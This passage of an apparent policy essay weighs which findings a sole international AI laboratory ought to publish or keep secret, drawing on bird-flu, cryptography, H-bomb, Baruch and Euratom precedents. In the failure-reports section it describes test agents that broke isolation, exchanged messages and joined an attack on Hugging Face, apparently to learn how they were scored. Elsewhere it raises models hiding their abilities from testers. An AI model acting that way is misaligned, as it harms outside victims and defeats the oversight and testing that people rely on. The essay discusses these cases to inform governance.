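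Supporters of publication reply that secrecy would slow the research itself. One commenter quoted a writer who compared interpretability to cars and software libraries, which became good through thousands of small changes by their users. The writer expected interpretability to mature in the same way, through common tools that ordinary engineers improve as they use them, and would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their own models. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also wanted a large and thriving field and thought that worrying about indirect effects on capabilities was too paralysing to be worthwhile. He added that most research that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing.

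Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, would prefer a large community whose members shared their findings freely with each other, kept them from everybody else, and did not use them to make AI stronger. A sole laboratory could meet the first two conditions, because its staff could talk to each other under a common duty of secrecy. But MAGIC would not meet the third, because it also plans to build stronger models once it can prove that the current ones are safe, and its capability researchers would want to use whatever the interpretability team learned.

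Some distinctions from this debate would still be useful to the laboratory. Hobbhahn and Chan regard basic insights into how networks work as the riskiest to publish, because they can lead to new designs. Methods that only detect something, such as a probe that shows whether a model represents a certain fact, seem less risky. Papers that add another example of something already known carry very little risk. The laboratory could probably publish detection methods early, and governments would also need them to check lawful models made by companies in their own territory.

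As with training methods, an insight that helped only very large models would be of little use to outsiders under the treaty, but one that reduced the compute needed for a given ability would still be dangerous to publish.

### What rival states could share

The laboratory's member states might include rivals, so it matters which subjects rivals can safely share. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks for a government that cooperates on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival in particular. It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. A partner might also misuse the arrangement, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of research and judge two of them easier for rivals to cooperate on than the others.

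Work on verification and protocols is easier to publish without giving away capabilities. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or data centre, such as how much compute a training run used. Publishing a method for this should not make any model more capable. Using the method might reveal details of chips or security arrangements to inspectors, but the parties can limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty did this for aerial photography by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to respond when a model crosses a danger threshold. They mostly consist of what everyone already knows, though states sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies.

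The harder areas are infrastructure and evaluations. People can use a shared computing cluster to build stronger models as well as to study safety. Evaluations can reveal techniques for getting more out of a model, and a measure of a dangerous ability also guides anyone trying to produce it. Testing a model's skill at cyberattacks may require secret knowledge of real networks. Bucknall and colleagues do not think governments should avoid these subjects, and they see less risk in cooperating on tests for false or biased answers.

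Their analysis does not apply perfectly to a sole laboratory, because it concerns governments working together, whereas a published paper reaches everyone, including criminals. It also does not weigh the risks against the benefits of cooperation in each area. But it suggests that a laboratory could publish almost everything about how states would verify the treaty. States would need this information to trust the treaty, and the public would learn little from it about how to control a very capable model.

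The *2026 Singapore Consensus* is more optimistic. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies and government institutes, contributed to it after a meeting in May 2026. It says that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", and compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Neither company gains when the other's aircraft crashes, since passengers may avoid flying. Casper and Mindermann cite Bucknall and colleagues in support, but they count some risk evaluations among the promising subjects for cooperation, whereas the earlier paper put evaluations in the harder group.

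The Consensus makes an exception for "areas of sensitive intellectual property", which for an AI company can cover a great deal. A laboratory without competitors would have less commercial reason to use this exception, so in principle it could share more than Boeing and Airbus do. However, the MAGIC example and the history of human feedback suggest that AI safety research cannot always be separated from capabilities, whereas an aircraft maker can usually explain why a part failed without helping anyone build a more dangerous aircraft.

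### Failure reports

A failure report may contain no new method, and other people need it soon enough to avoid the same mistake. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's openly available AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

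On 26 August OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI, published their own reports the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

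Any organisation that runs many agents can use these facts to check whether its agents are really isolated, but the facts would not help a criminal break into a company. A failure report can therefore be easier to publish in part than a safety method, because the published version can describe what failed and leave out the technical steps that would let somebody repeat it. The organisation that was attacked, and others with the same weakness, would still need to receive those steps privately.

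OpenAI also kept the weights of its leading models private, as it normally does, so readers could not run the same agents to test the reports' explanations. METR described its investigation as brief, and it must have depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence about the agents' reasoning. Even so, three separate accounts are better than one, and the five weeks between OpenAI's discovery and the reports seem a reasonable delay for an investigation of this size.

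The public first heard of the attack from its victim, an independent company. Many failures at a sole laboratory would have no outside victim to report them. If a model deceived its testers, or if staff abandoned a training run because they could not control it, only the laboratory would know.

Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and so miss failures that never became public. They want governments to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before a developer has to report it, and who should receive which details. Casper and Mindermann also call for shared reporting, which could use a common registry. A laboratory might object that reporting a failure can reveal a capability. Announcing that a model had learned to hide its abilities from testers, for example, would tell other developers that this is possible and might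 encourage a few to try. But the laboratory's member states would need that news more than almost anything else it could publish, because they would rely on those tests to decide whether the laboratory could safely build a stronger model.

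## Who should decide which findings are too dangerous to publish?

Whatever publication rule the laboratory adopted, someone would have to apply it, and many findings would be hard to judge. Training on human feedback looked like safety research in 2017 and helped to start a commercial boom five years later. The people judging such a paper might also have their own reasons for wanting it published or suppressed. In other fields, governments and scientists have tried an advisory board, a voluntary agreement, a court order and a general rule. These differed in how well the decision-makers understood the finding, what they stood to gain, how fast they acted and whether a scientist who disagreed could appeal.

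### An advisory board: the bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams wrote papers showing how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam mutated the wild virus and let it evolve in ferrets until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

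The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the papers were safe to publish. The board was created in 2005, following alarm over the 2001 anthrax letters, and its members included biologists, doctors, lawyers and security specialists. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 article reprinted from *Nature*, reports that couriers delivered the manuscripts to eight members on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The whole board then spent five and a half weeks on them, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls.

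On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. It had never recommended a restriction before. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members wrote that they had been unanimous. One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had disliked the idea of redaction until he saw how easily others could repeat the experiments.

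Nobody could carry out the advice. The director of the NIH told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Redaction also threatened a May 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples and the benefits of studying them. Officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, thought the United States was withholding information they needed. By March 2012 the board could recommend only full publication or none.

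The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. By then the researchers had explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some members had not understood. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The board favoured open communication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. The majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for them in the wild. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared as deadly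 as the original strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance could use the information in time, and feared that attention to these mutations would distract officials from more important ones.

The board's members disagreed partly over a fact about the virus, even though they had all read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings. David Relman, who voted against publication, complained that he had too little time to assess new data that had not been peer-reviewed. Michael Osterholm, another member, wrote afterwards that the presentations had been one-sided, and that Fouchier had mentioned a further mutation that made the virus airborne and deadly. The NIH official who ran the board disagreed with Osterholm's complaints.

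The board's position was also awkward because the NIH had paid for the research, managed the board and funded many of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending his funder, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute concerned, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". A sole AI laboratory would have more trouble finding independent experts. Few people outside it would have recent experience of very large models, and many of those would hope to work there.

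The process was slow. A panel that took five and a half weeks over every two papers would review about 19 a year, and a large laboratory might produce that many in a month. Fouchier and Kawaoka also had no formal right of appeal. They got a second hearing because governments and flu researchers objected to the first result and the NIH asked the board to reconsider.

The board could only advise, but the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the revised paper to *Science*. It granted one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the following year, though an appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds. An AI laboratory's treaty would need to settle whether a host country could require an export licence for a paper the laboratory had already approved.

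Several participants thought the review had come far too late. In 2004 a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, and the flu work matched at least two of them. The panel that set the flu research priorities in 2006 had paid little attention to misuse. On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to identify such projects and monitor them throughout. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, objected that the policy did not require reviewers to be disinterested.

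The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* gives this job to the funder. Before funding risky biology, a funder would check that the researchers had a plan for handling sensitive results and would pause and report any dangerous surprise. An AI laboratory could easily do the same, since it would approve its own projects. But NTI had not yet finished its guidance for purely computational work, and AI researchers are often surprised by what a model can do after training.

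### A voluntary agreement: the cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the American government and breaks those of other countries, had cryptography mostly to itself until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish on it. The agency feared that their papers would expose weaknesses in American codes or show foreign governments that their own codes were insecure.

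In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that a conference at Cornell University might break arms-export rules. The conference went ahead. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would stand behind them, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had written on his own initiative.

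According to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), Justice Department lawyers had concluded in 1978 that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing their ideas was unconstitutional. Inman then asked the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to find a solution, and it convened a study group. The NSA wanted a law making it a crime to publish some cryptographic work without its permission. The group refused to support such a law and proposed a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could suggest changes.

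George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, opposing any government review of academic research. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, then lifted it after protests. Other cryptographers also disliked the scheme. Pierce quotes the writer James Bamford's judgment that the people it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it.

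The NSA probably understood cryptography better than any other reviewer, but it had a strong interest in the result, because a paper that gave banks and private citizens better codes would make its own work harder. Some critics already suspected it of helping to design a civilian encryption standard just weak enough for the agency to break. The intelligence service of a member state would be in the same position if a sole AI laboratory found a way to detect flaws in widely used software. The service could advise on the danger better than almost anybody, but it might want to keep the method for its own use.

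An author who disagreed with the NSA could ignore its advice, so no appeal was needed. That protected researchers but left the public unprotected from a dangerous paper. In this case openness turned out well, because methods from that period of public research now protect online payments.

Pierce's comparison with earlier voluntary schemes suggests when researchers or reporters might cooperate. American press censorship in the First World War largely failed because newspapers outside the scheme printed the information anyway. A Commerce Department programme of 1954, which tried to stop businesses from sending unclassified data abroad, did little better. Compliance was good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code naming the types of military information to withhold. Gregory Breit's committee of physicists also operated in wartime and dealt with one narrow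 subject. A sole AI laboratory could require review in its own staff's contracts, but it would depend on outside researchers to cooperate voluntarily unless the treaty also controlled what they published.

### A court: *The Progressive*

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer opposed to nuclear weapons, wrote it and said he had used only unclassified sources. The government said the article contained restricted data, the "born secret" category of atomic information, and asked a federal court to block its publication.

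Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March. Warren (1979) explains in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that he wanted it to be as short as possible, and he scheduled a full hearing for a week later. After the hearing, which took place on 26 March, he banned publication until a trial. He had first pleaded with the magazine to censor itself, according to the newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, and it had also refused a government offer to rewrite the article.

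*United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes the case as one of the few in which an American court has blocked publication in this way. Warren reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

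A judge who weighs the mistakes as Warren did will nearly always choose secrecy, because a free-speech violation looks small beside a nuclear war, however unlikely the war. To avoid this, he would have to ask how much the article raised the chance of war. On this point, scientists quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could work out the secret from public documents. Smyth and Tolman had used a similar test in 1945. Answering the flu board's question, whether anybody could directly misuse the information soon, also takes more evidence than Warren's comparison does. Lawyers for an AI laboratory could easily describe almost any training method as a step towards human extinction, so a court or panel that reasoned as Warren did would seldom allow one to be published.

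The order made the facts harder to examine. A reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent a week in public libraries and wrote his own article about hydrogen bombs, which *The Progressive* offered to the appeal court as evidence. In a June 1979 recording from Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor told his audience that he could not even say whether the *Sentinel* article was accurate.

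The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. After another newspaper published the disputed information in September, the government asked the court to lift the order, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. The appeal court never ruled on the merits. No country is known to have built a bomb with the article's help, though a country that had would be unlikely to admit it.

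Warren knew less physics than the witnesses on either side, but he had no stake in the bomb programme or the magazine, and the editors could appeal his ruling. A scientist at an international laboratory might have no judge to go to, because international organisations are usually immune from national courts. CERN has this immunity, and its staff take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. A sole laboratory's treaty could create a similar tribunal for publication disputes. The judges would need access to the secret findings and to technical advisers who did not work for the laboratory. Otherwise they would have to rely on the laboratory's account of the danger.

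### A general rule: NSDD-189

The quarrel over cryptography led to a broader review of science and secrecy in 1982. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that the review concluded "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. President Reagan largely accepted this argument in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

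The directive covers fundamental research that the federal government funds at universities and laboratories. It defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, not industrial development or work that firms and governments usually keep private. Under the directive, the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the research. It should decide whether classification will be needed before awarding a grant, and review the decision periodically. The administration of George W. Bush confirmed in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, that the policy still applied.

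Such a rule saves time because nobody has to review most papers, and it discourages officials from inventing vague categories of sensitive but unclassified work. The bird flu case shows the rule's limits. The government had not classified the research, so it could only ask the authors and journals to leave out details. The government's 2012 policy on risky biology kept that structure, under which an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop paying for it if nothing else would reduce the danger enough.

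NSDD-189 relies on the habits of a scientific community to show which research people "ordinarily" publish. A sole laboratory would have to decide that for itself, and could make secrecy look ordinary by publishing little. Much of its work on training methods would also resemble industrial development, which the directive does not protect. A treaty could fix the first problem by listing subjects the laboratory must publish, such as methods for verifying the treaty and reports of serious failures. A person or body would still have to decide on findings that were not on the list.

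### The MIRI treaty's research controls

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much more restrictive scheme. It appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and *Article VIII* of the treaty defines five categories of "Restricted Research":

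- better methods for creating frontier models, if they improve a model's abilities or make developing, deploying or using AI more efficient
- training methods that spread the work over many separate computers, or that suit consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

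The ISIA's Research Controls division would decide which of this research governments only had to monitor (Controlled Research) and which they had to prevent (Banned Research). The ban would cover publishing, teaching, funding, hosting and supervising Banned Research. The division could change the boundary between the two groups, and even the five categories themselves, by following a procedure in Article III.

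Under that procedure, the agency's Director-General proposes changes and an Executive Council approves them. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can redraw the boundaries immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council agrees to it. Five of the council's 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten go to countries elected for two-year terms. The council first tries to reach a consensus. If it has not done so after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of its members. Six countries at a meeting of ten could therefore ban a field of research, and no permanent member could veto the ban.

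A later paper by MIRI staff, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a council that would start much smaller, with the United States and China as its first members. Others could join later. The small membership is meant to let the council change the rules quickly. With only two members, both would presumably have to agree, so each would have a veto.

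Researchers would have little protection if the division made a mistake. They could ask it to clarify or move a boundary, but it would have no deadline for replying, and they could not appeal to anyone independent. Companies that want to train a medium-sized model have more protection, because the run may go ahead if the ISIA does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period, but governments can appeal against excessive delay. The treaty's dispute procedure is open only to governments, so a scientist would need her own government to take up her case.

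Article IX of the treaty deals with enforcement. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them where the limits were and imposed penalties. The ISIA could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The countries would also set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A scientist who found a more efficient training method during lawful work could then report it through that system instead of publishing it in a journal. In 1940, Fermi and Szilard had to create such an arrangement themselves.

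These articles would govern AI research in general and contain no specific rules for a sole laboratory's output. The treaty does not create a joint laboratory. In the later paper, MIRI's staff mention a globally monitored development project only as one of the conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions. Governments that wanted both the treaty and a laboratory would have to write an exemption, since most of the laboratory's capability research would fall into the first category. They would also have to decide whether the exemption covered publishing the research as well as doing it.

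The first category would probably restrict much safety research too. Interpretability work that contributed to a faster model design, as the study of induction heads did, could count as "efficiency" research once somebody noticed the connection. An agency whose only purpose is to prevent superintelligence would have little reason to interpret that term narrowly.

### Forethought's voting rule

Forethought's international project has no separate body for judging research, so its member states would decide by vote, with votes based on each country's share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that keep to the limits on training and do not attack members. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would not get votes.

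The United States alone would have the simple majority needed for routine decisions, but not the two thirds needed for major ones. In the main proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

Neither the main proposal nor the draft treaty lists publication as a major decision. The proposal lists alignment targets (the basic aims and limits that developers train into a model), releases of model weights and decisions to deploy a model. The treaty's longer list adds matters such as the choice of contractor, the exclusion of members, amendments and enforcement. Its clause on transferring intellectual property would not cover publication, because publishing a training method does not transfer ownership of it. The United States could therefore publish a method or withhold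 a failure report over the objections of every other member.

Other members could dispute this reading. Both lists open with "include", so a government could claim that a decision about a particular paper was important enough to count as major. But Forethought does not explain who would settle that dispute, and if the members voted on it as an ordinary question, the United States would win. The project also needs a two-thirds vote to adopt its policy on safe scaling, and members could try to put publication rules into that policy. The best time to add publication to the list of major decisions would be before anyone signed the treaty, because amending it afterwards is itself a major decision and would require American consent.

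The two-thirds rule might also be a weaker check than it looks. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs almost 15 more percentage points, and the other eight founders hold 15. They would all have to agree unless some later members did. But some shares belong to companies, which cannot vote, or are for countries that might not join. Forethought does not explain whether these count towards the total. The American share of the votes depends heavily on the answer:

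| Shares that count as votes | Share of all equity | American share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 52% |
| All except those reserved for countries in good standing | 90% | 57.8% |
| All except the 23% for later members, if companies bought it all | 77% | 67.5% |
| Only those of the nine founders | 67% | 77.6% |

In the last two cases, the draft treaty would let the United States pass major decisions alone, including a release of weights. Forethought's summary puts the American vote at 52 per cent, so Forethought presumably intends all shares to count. The founders' agreement in the main proposal would prevent the problem whichever shares count, which is a good reason to restore it to the treaty.

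Forethought accepts American control of most decisions because it doubts that the United States would join otherwise, and because a project that needed wide agreement for everything would move slowly. This is a reasonable argument for decisions about buying chips or hiring staff, but it is weaker for publication, where a mistake could reduce every member's security and nobody could reverse it. An American majority would also have its own interest in secrecy, because the contractors would probably be American companies that might prefer to keep a useful method private.

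### A national veto, an expert panel or the director

A treaty could give every member state the power to block a paper. Governments that have given up their own advanced AI might insist on this. A state also knows its own weaknesses, such as flaws in its power grid, better than any international panel. Osterholm repeatedly told the flu board that "You can't unring a bell," and delay is easier to correct than publication.

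If every member government had a veto, more papers would be blocked as membership grew. Suppose that each government independently objected to one paper in twenty. About 63 per cent of papers would survive with nine members, and only 46 per cent with fifteen. Each government would also need officials to read the unpublished papers, so many more people would know the secrets. Some objections would have little to do with danger. A government might block a paper because the paper embarrassed a company from its own country, or because the government's intelligence service was already using the finding. These problems would be smaller if a state could veto only information about its own vulnerabilities and had to explain its reasons to the other members in confidence.

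An expert panel would understand the papers better than diplomats. It could also publish its reasons, as the flu board did for both its majority and its minority, so that outsiders could judge them even without seeing the finding. Member states could draw some of the experts from their own AI testing institutes and pay them for fixed terms, which would make them less dependent on the laboratory than the flu board's members were on the NIH. The experts would still depend on the laboratory for evidence. Relman and Osterholm objected to the way officials had presented the flu research to them, but they could consult virologists elsewhere, and the panel would have no other laboratory to consult. The panel could manage its workload by reviewing only papers that the laboratory's staff had marked as doubtful, but then the staff would be making most of the decisions.

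The laboratory's director could act within a day and would know about related work unknown to outsiders. This knowledge matters most when an apparently harmless paper supplies the missing part of a dangerous method. But funders and governments would judge the director by the laboratory's results, so the director would be tempted to announce successes and hold back failures. General Groves had similar powers in the Manhattan Project, where he ran both the work and its security and had the final say over what Smyth's official history could include. Staff could provide some check on the director if they had a safe way to report concealment. MIRI's treaty would protect people who report violations to the ISIA or a government, and cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent such reports.

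The same treaty's 30-day limit may be the most useful idea for dividing the work. A director could hold back a doubtful paper immediately, and an expert panel would have a month to confirm the decision. If the panel did nothing, the laboratory would have to publish. The director could not use delay to bury a result, and the scientist would get a second opinion without asking for one. But if the panel simply missed the deadline, the paper would be published and nobody could recall it, so automatic publication would suit failure reports much better than training methods.

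## Would secrecy cost the laboratory its member states' trust?

A government that gave up its own advanced AI work to join the laboratory would need to know whether the laboratory was keeping its models under control and sticking to its mandate, and whether the host country was benefiting more than other members.

The MAGIC plan would make it hard for most member states to find out what the laboratory is doing. It would vet what members' own researchers may see, and Hausenloy and colleagues call for "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". Signatories would check each other's enforcement of the moratorium. The paper mentions a monitoring agency to make sure that people follow the best safety techniques, but leaves open whether the agency could look inside the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues object that a few companies now know far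 more than governments do, but under their plan one international body would know far more than most of the governments that paid for it.

Putting the laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore would partly address the fear of favouritism, because a neutral host would be less likely to seize the results or read the staff's messages. But American scientists would probably still hold many of the senior posts, and other members might reasonably wonder what those scientists told their own government.

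Members could learn much of what they need to know without learning how to train a model. A government needs a record of the laboratory's training runs to check that they halted after a failed test. It needs to know which countries received which findings, and when, to check for favouritism. Control is harder to check, because a test result means little to someone who doesn't know how the testers got it or how the model had changed since the previous test. Secrecy about training methods might therefore reduce members' trust only a little, provided that they could see how the laboratory behaved.

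### Whom does the secrecy shut out?

A laboratory can keep a finding from the public, from countries outside the treaty, or from some of its own members.

Secrecy from the public does the least direct harm to trust between governments. A minister who has read everything can vouch for the laboratory, as ministers do for their armed forces. Trouble comes when voters learn of a problem from somebody else. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the first attempts to control nuclear weapons, argues that people without access to secrets often favour cooperation more than insiders do, but also panic more easily. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies turned much of the American public against international control of atomic energy. Rumours that a congressional committee would investigate staff at Oak Ridge made even scientists less willing to support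 it.

Members would generally welcome keeping research secret from non-members, since this stops countries that refused the treaty from benefiting anyway. But an excluded country might suspect the members of building a weapon, and spy on the laboratory or start a hidden project, which would weaken the ban. Spying would also affect members, because a scandal would tempt the laboratory to restrict its own foreign scientists.

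Secrecy damages trust most when the laboratory keeps findings from only some members. An excluded government cannot tell whether the laboratory is hiding a finding for safety or as a favour to another member. It will want to know what the countries with access are doing with the information, and if its citizens already work at the laboratory, spying may be the easiest way to find out. If the laboratory catches one of them spying, it will probably share even less with that country. A large country could then withdraw and restart its own programme with the scientists it called home, as Britain built its own bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with it in 1946. A small country that could not build advanced AI might instead quietly enforce the ban on its own companies less strictly.

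### Baruch and the order of disclosure

The closest precedent for a sole AI laboratory is a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The United Nations had just set up a commission on the problem, and the State Department asked five consultants for a plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material, and do its own research on weapons. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. If a government did anything else with uranium, everybody would recognise it as a warning.

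The five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal wrote that if countries developed atomic energy separately, the mere fact of secrecy would be "a constant source of fear, incitement and friction". They said delegates at the United Nations would need to know enough to "recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". A government can meet that standard without disclosing every secret, since a delegate who understands the subject as a whole can notice a gap.

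The consultants therefore proposed to release American knowledge in stages. Delegates would get theoretical and descriptive facts at once. The authority would get practical knowledge as it took up each kind of work, starting with uranium ore, and would learn about weapons only when it began to study them. To see which secrets the first stage would reveal, the consultants compared the facts that delegates needed with the recommendations of Tolman's committee, which had divided the secrets into those the government should release promptly, those it should release eventually, and those it should keep unless effective international control existed. Many of the necessary facts were already public, and many others were in the group for prompt release. The rest amounted to about a third of the group for eventual release, and none came from the last group, which the scientists most wanted to protect.

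The consultants admitted that early disclosure might help a country negotiating in bad faith. They could not estimate how much time it would save a rival, and thought it might be a year or so, or none. But they warned that if the United States released information too cautiously, the authority might never be created.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, Baruch kept the stages and made further disclosure depend on ratification of the treaty. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full production knowledge only after an adequate system of control was working. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Only the authority would have the right to study atomic explosives, because he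 thought it had to know more than anybody else to recognise cheating.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the steps in the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb first, and one United Nations committee would then organise the exchange of atomic information while another made sure everyone obeyed. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on atomicarchive.com, Soviet officials argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to pressure everyone else. Neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and OSTI's *international control* describes Baruch's plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

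Under Baruch's sequence, a country would open its mines and laboratories to the authority and give up its own bomb project before it learned most of what the Americans knew. If the arrangement then collapsed, the United States would still have its bombs and factories. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes this point to reassure Americans, but it was an equally good reason for Moscow to refuse. Members of MAGIC would face the same sequence, because they would stop their own work when the treaty took effect and receive findings later, after vetting. Governments could reduce this problem by letting prospective members examine the founders' existing safety tests and incident records before the ban began.

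A different order of disclosure might not have saved the plan in 1946. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Most of the papers from Stalin's files date from the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, so they reveal less about his first reaction. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch's team preferred no deal to a more generous one because it expected the American lead to last for decades. Both governments had other reasons to refuse, and the order of disclosure gave each a respectable reason to state in public.

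Secrecy also led the Americans to overestimate the strength of their position. General Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman believed him. Groves was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium ore, which he refused to discuss. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard correctly thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore and build a bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules had kept them from arguing the case properly.

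Military planners were no better informed. In January 1946 they drew up a plan that required 196 atomic bombs for attacks on 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. A government with a seat on an AI laboratory's council could make the same sort of mistake if its minister hadn't seen the files and the director could use that to dismiss every objection.

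### Euratom's shared secrets

Six western European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. They expected some of their joint research to have military uses, and Articles 24 to 27 of the founding treaty set rules for such research.

When the Commission, Euratom's executive, thinks disclosing a result could harm any member state's defence interests, it gives the result a provisional security grade. It must immediately send the information to every member state, and each must protect it. The members then have three months to ask for the grade to be kept, changed or dropped. After that, the highest grade requested applies, and only a unanimous vote of the Council, where the member governments sit, can lower it.

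A single government can therefore keep a result from the public indefinitely, but not from the other members. Each state can also require the Commission to license a classified invention that the state or its companies need. In a sole AI laboratory, these rules would deal with the most harmful kind of secrecy, which is secrecy among members. If the laboratory discovered that a model could hide its abilities from testers, every member would be told at the same time, including any that the others distrusted.

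The drawback, as with a national veto, is that restrictions accumulate as membership grows. If each government independently objected to one result in twenty, six members would raise the grade of about 26 per cent of results and 27 members about 75 per cent. The members did try to limit this. A 1958 regulation, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities, reserves the top grade for cases with "extremely serious consequences" for a member's defence, and the treaty requires the state that asked for classification to compensate a patent applicant for any resulting financial loss. The compensation rule is a sensible incentive, but it covers only patents, and a government might be willing to pay.

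Euratom is only modest evidence that such rules work, because its members did their most sensitive research at home. France, for example, tested its own bomb in 1960. National patent applications also follow a different rule, because the country of origin can refuse, for defence reasons, to let other members use the contents or pass them on. A sole AI laboratory would do the sensitive work itself, so its members would argue much harder about who could read it.

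### Urenco and the Khan theft

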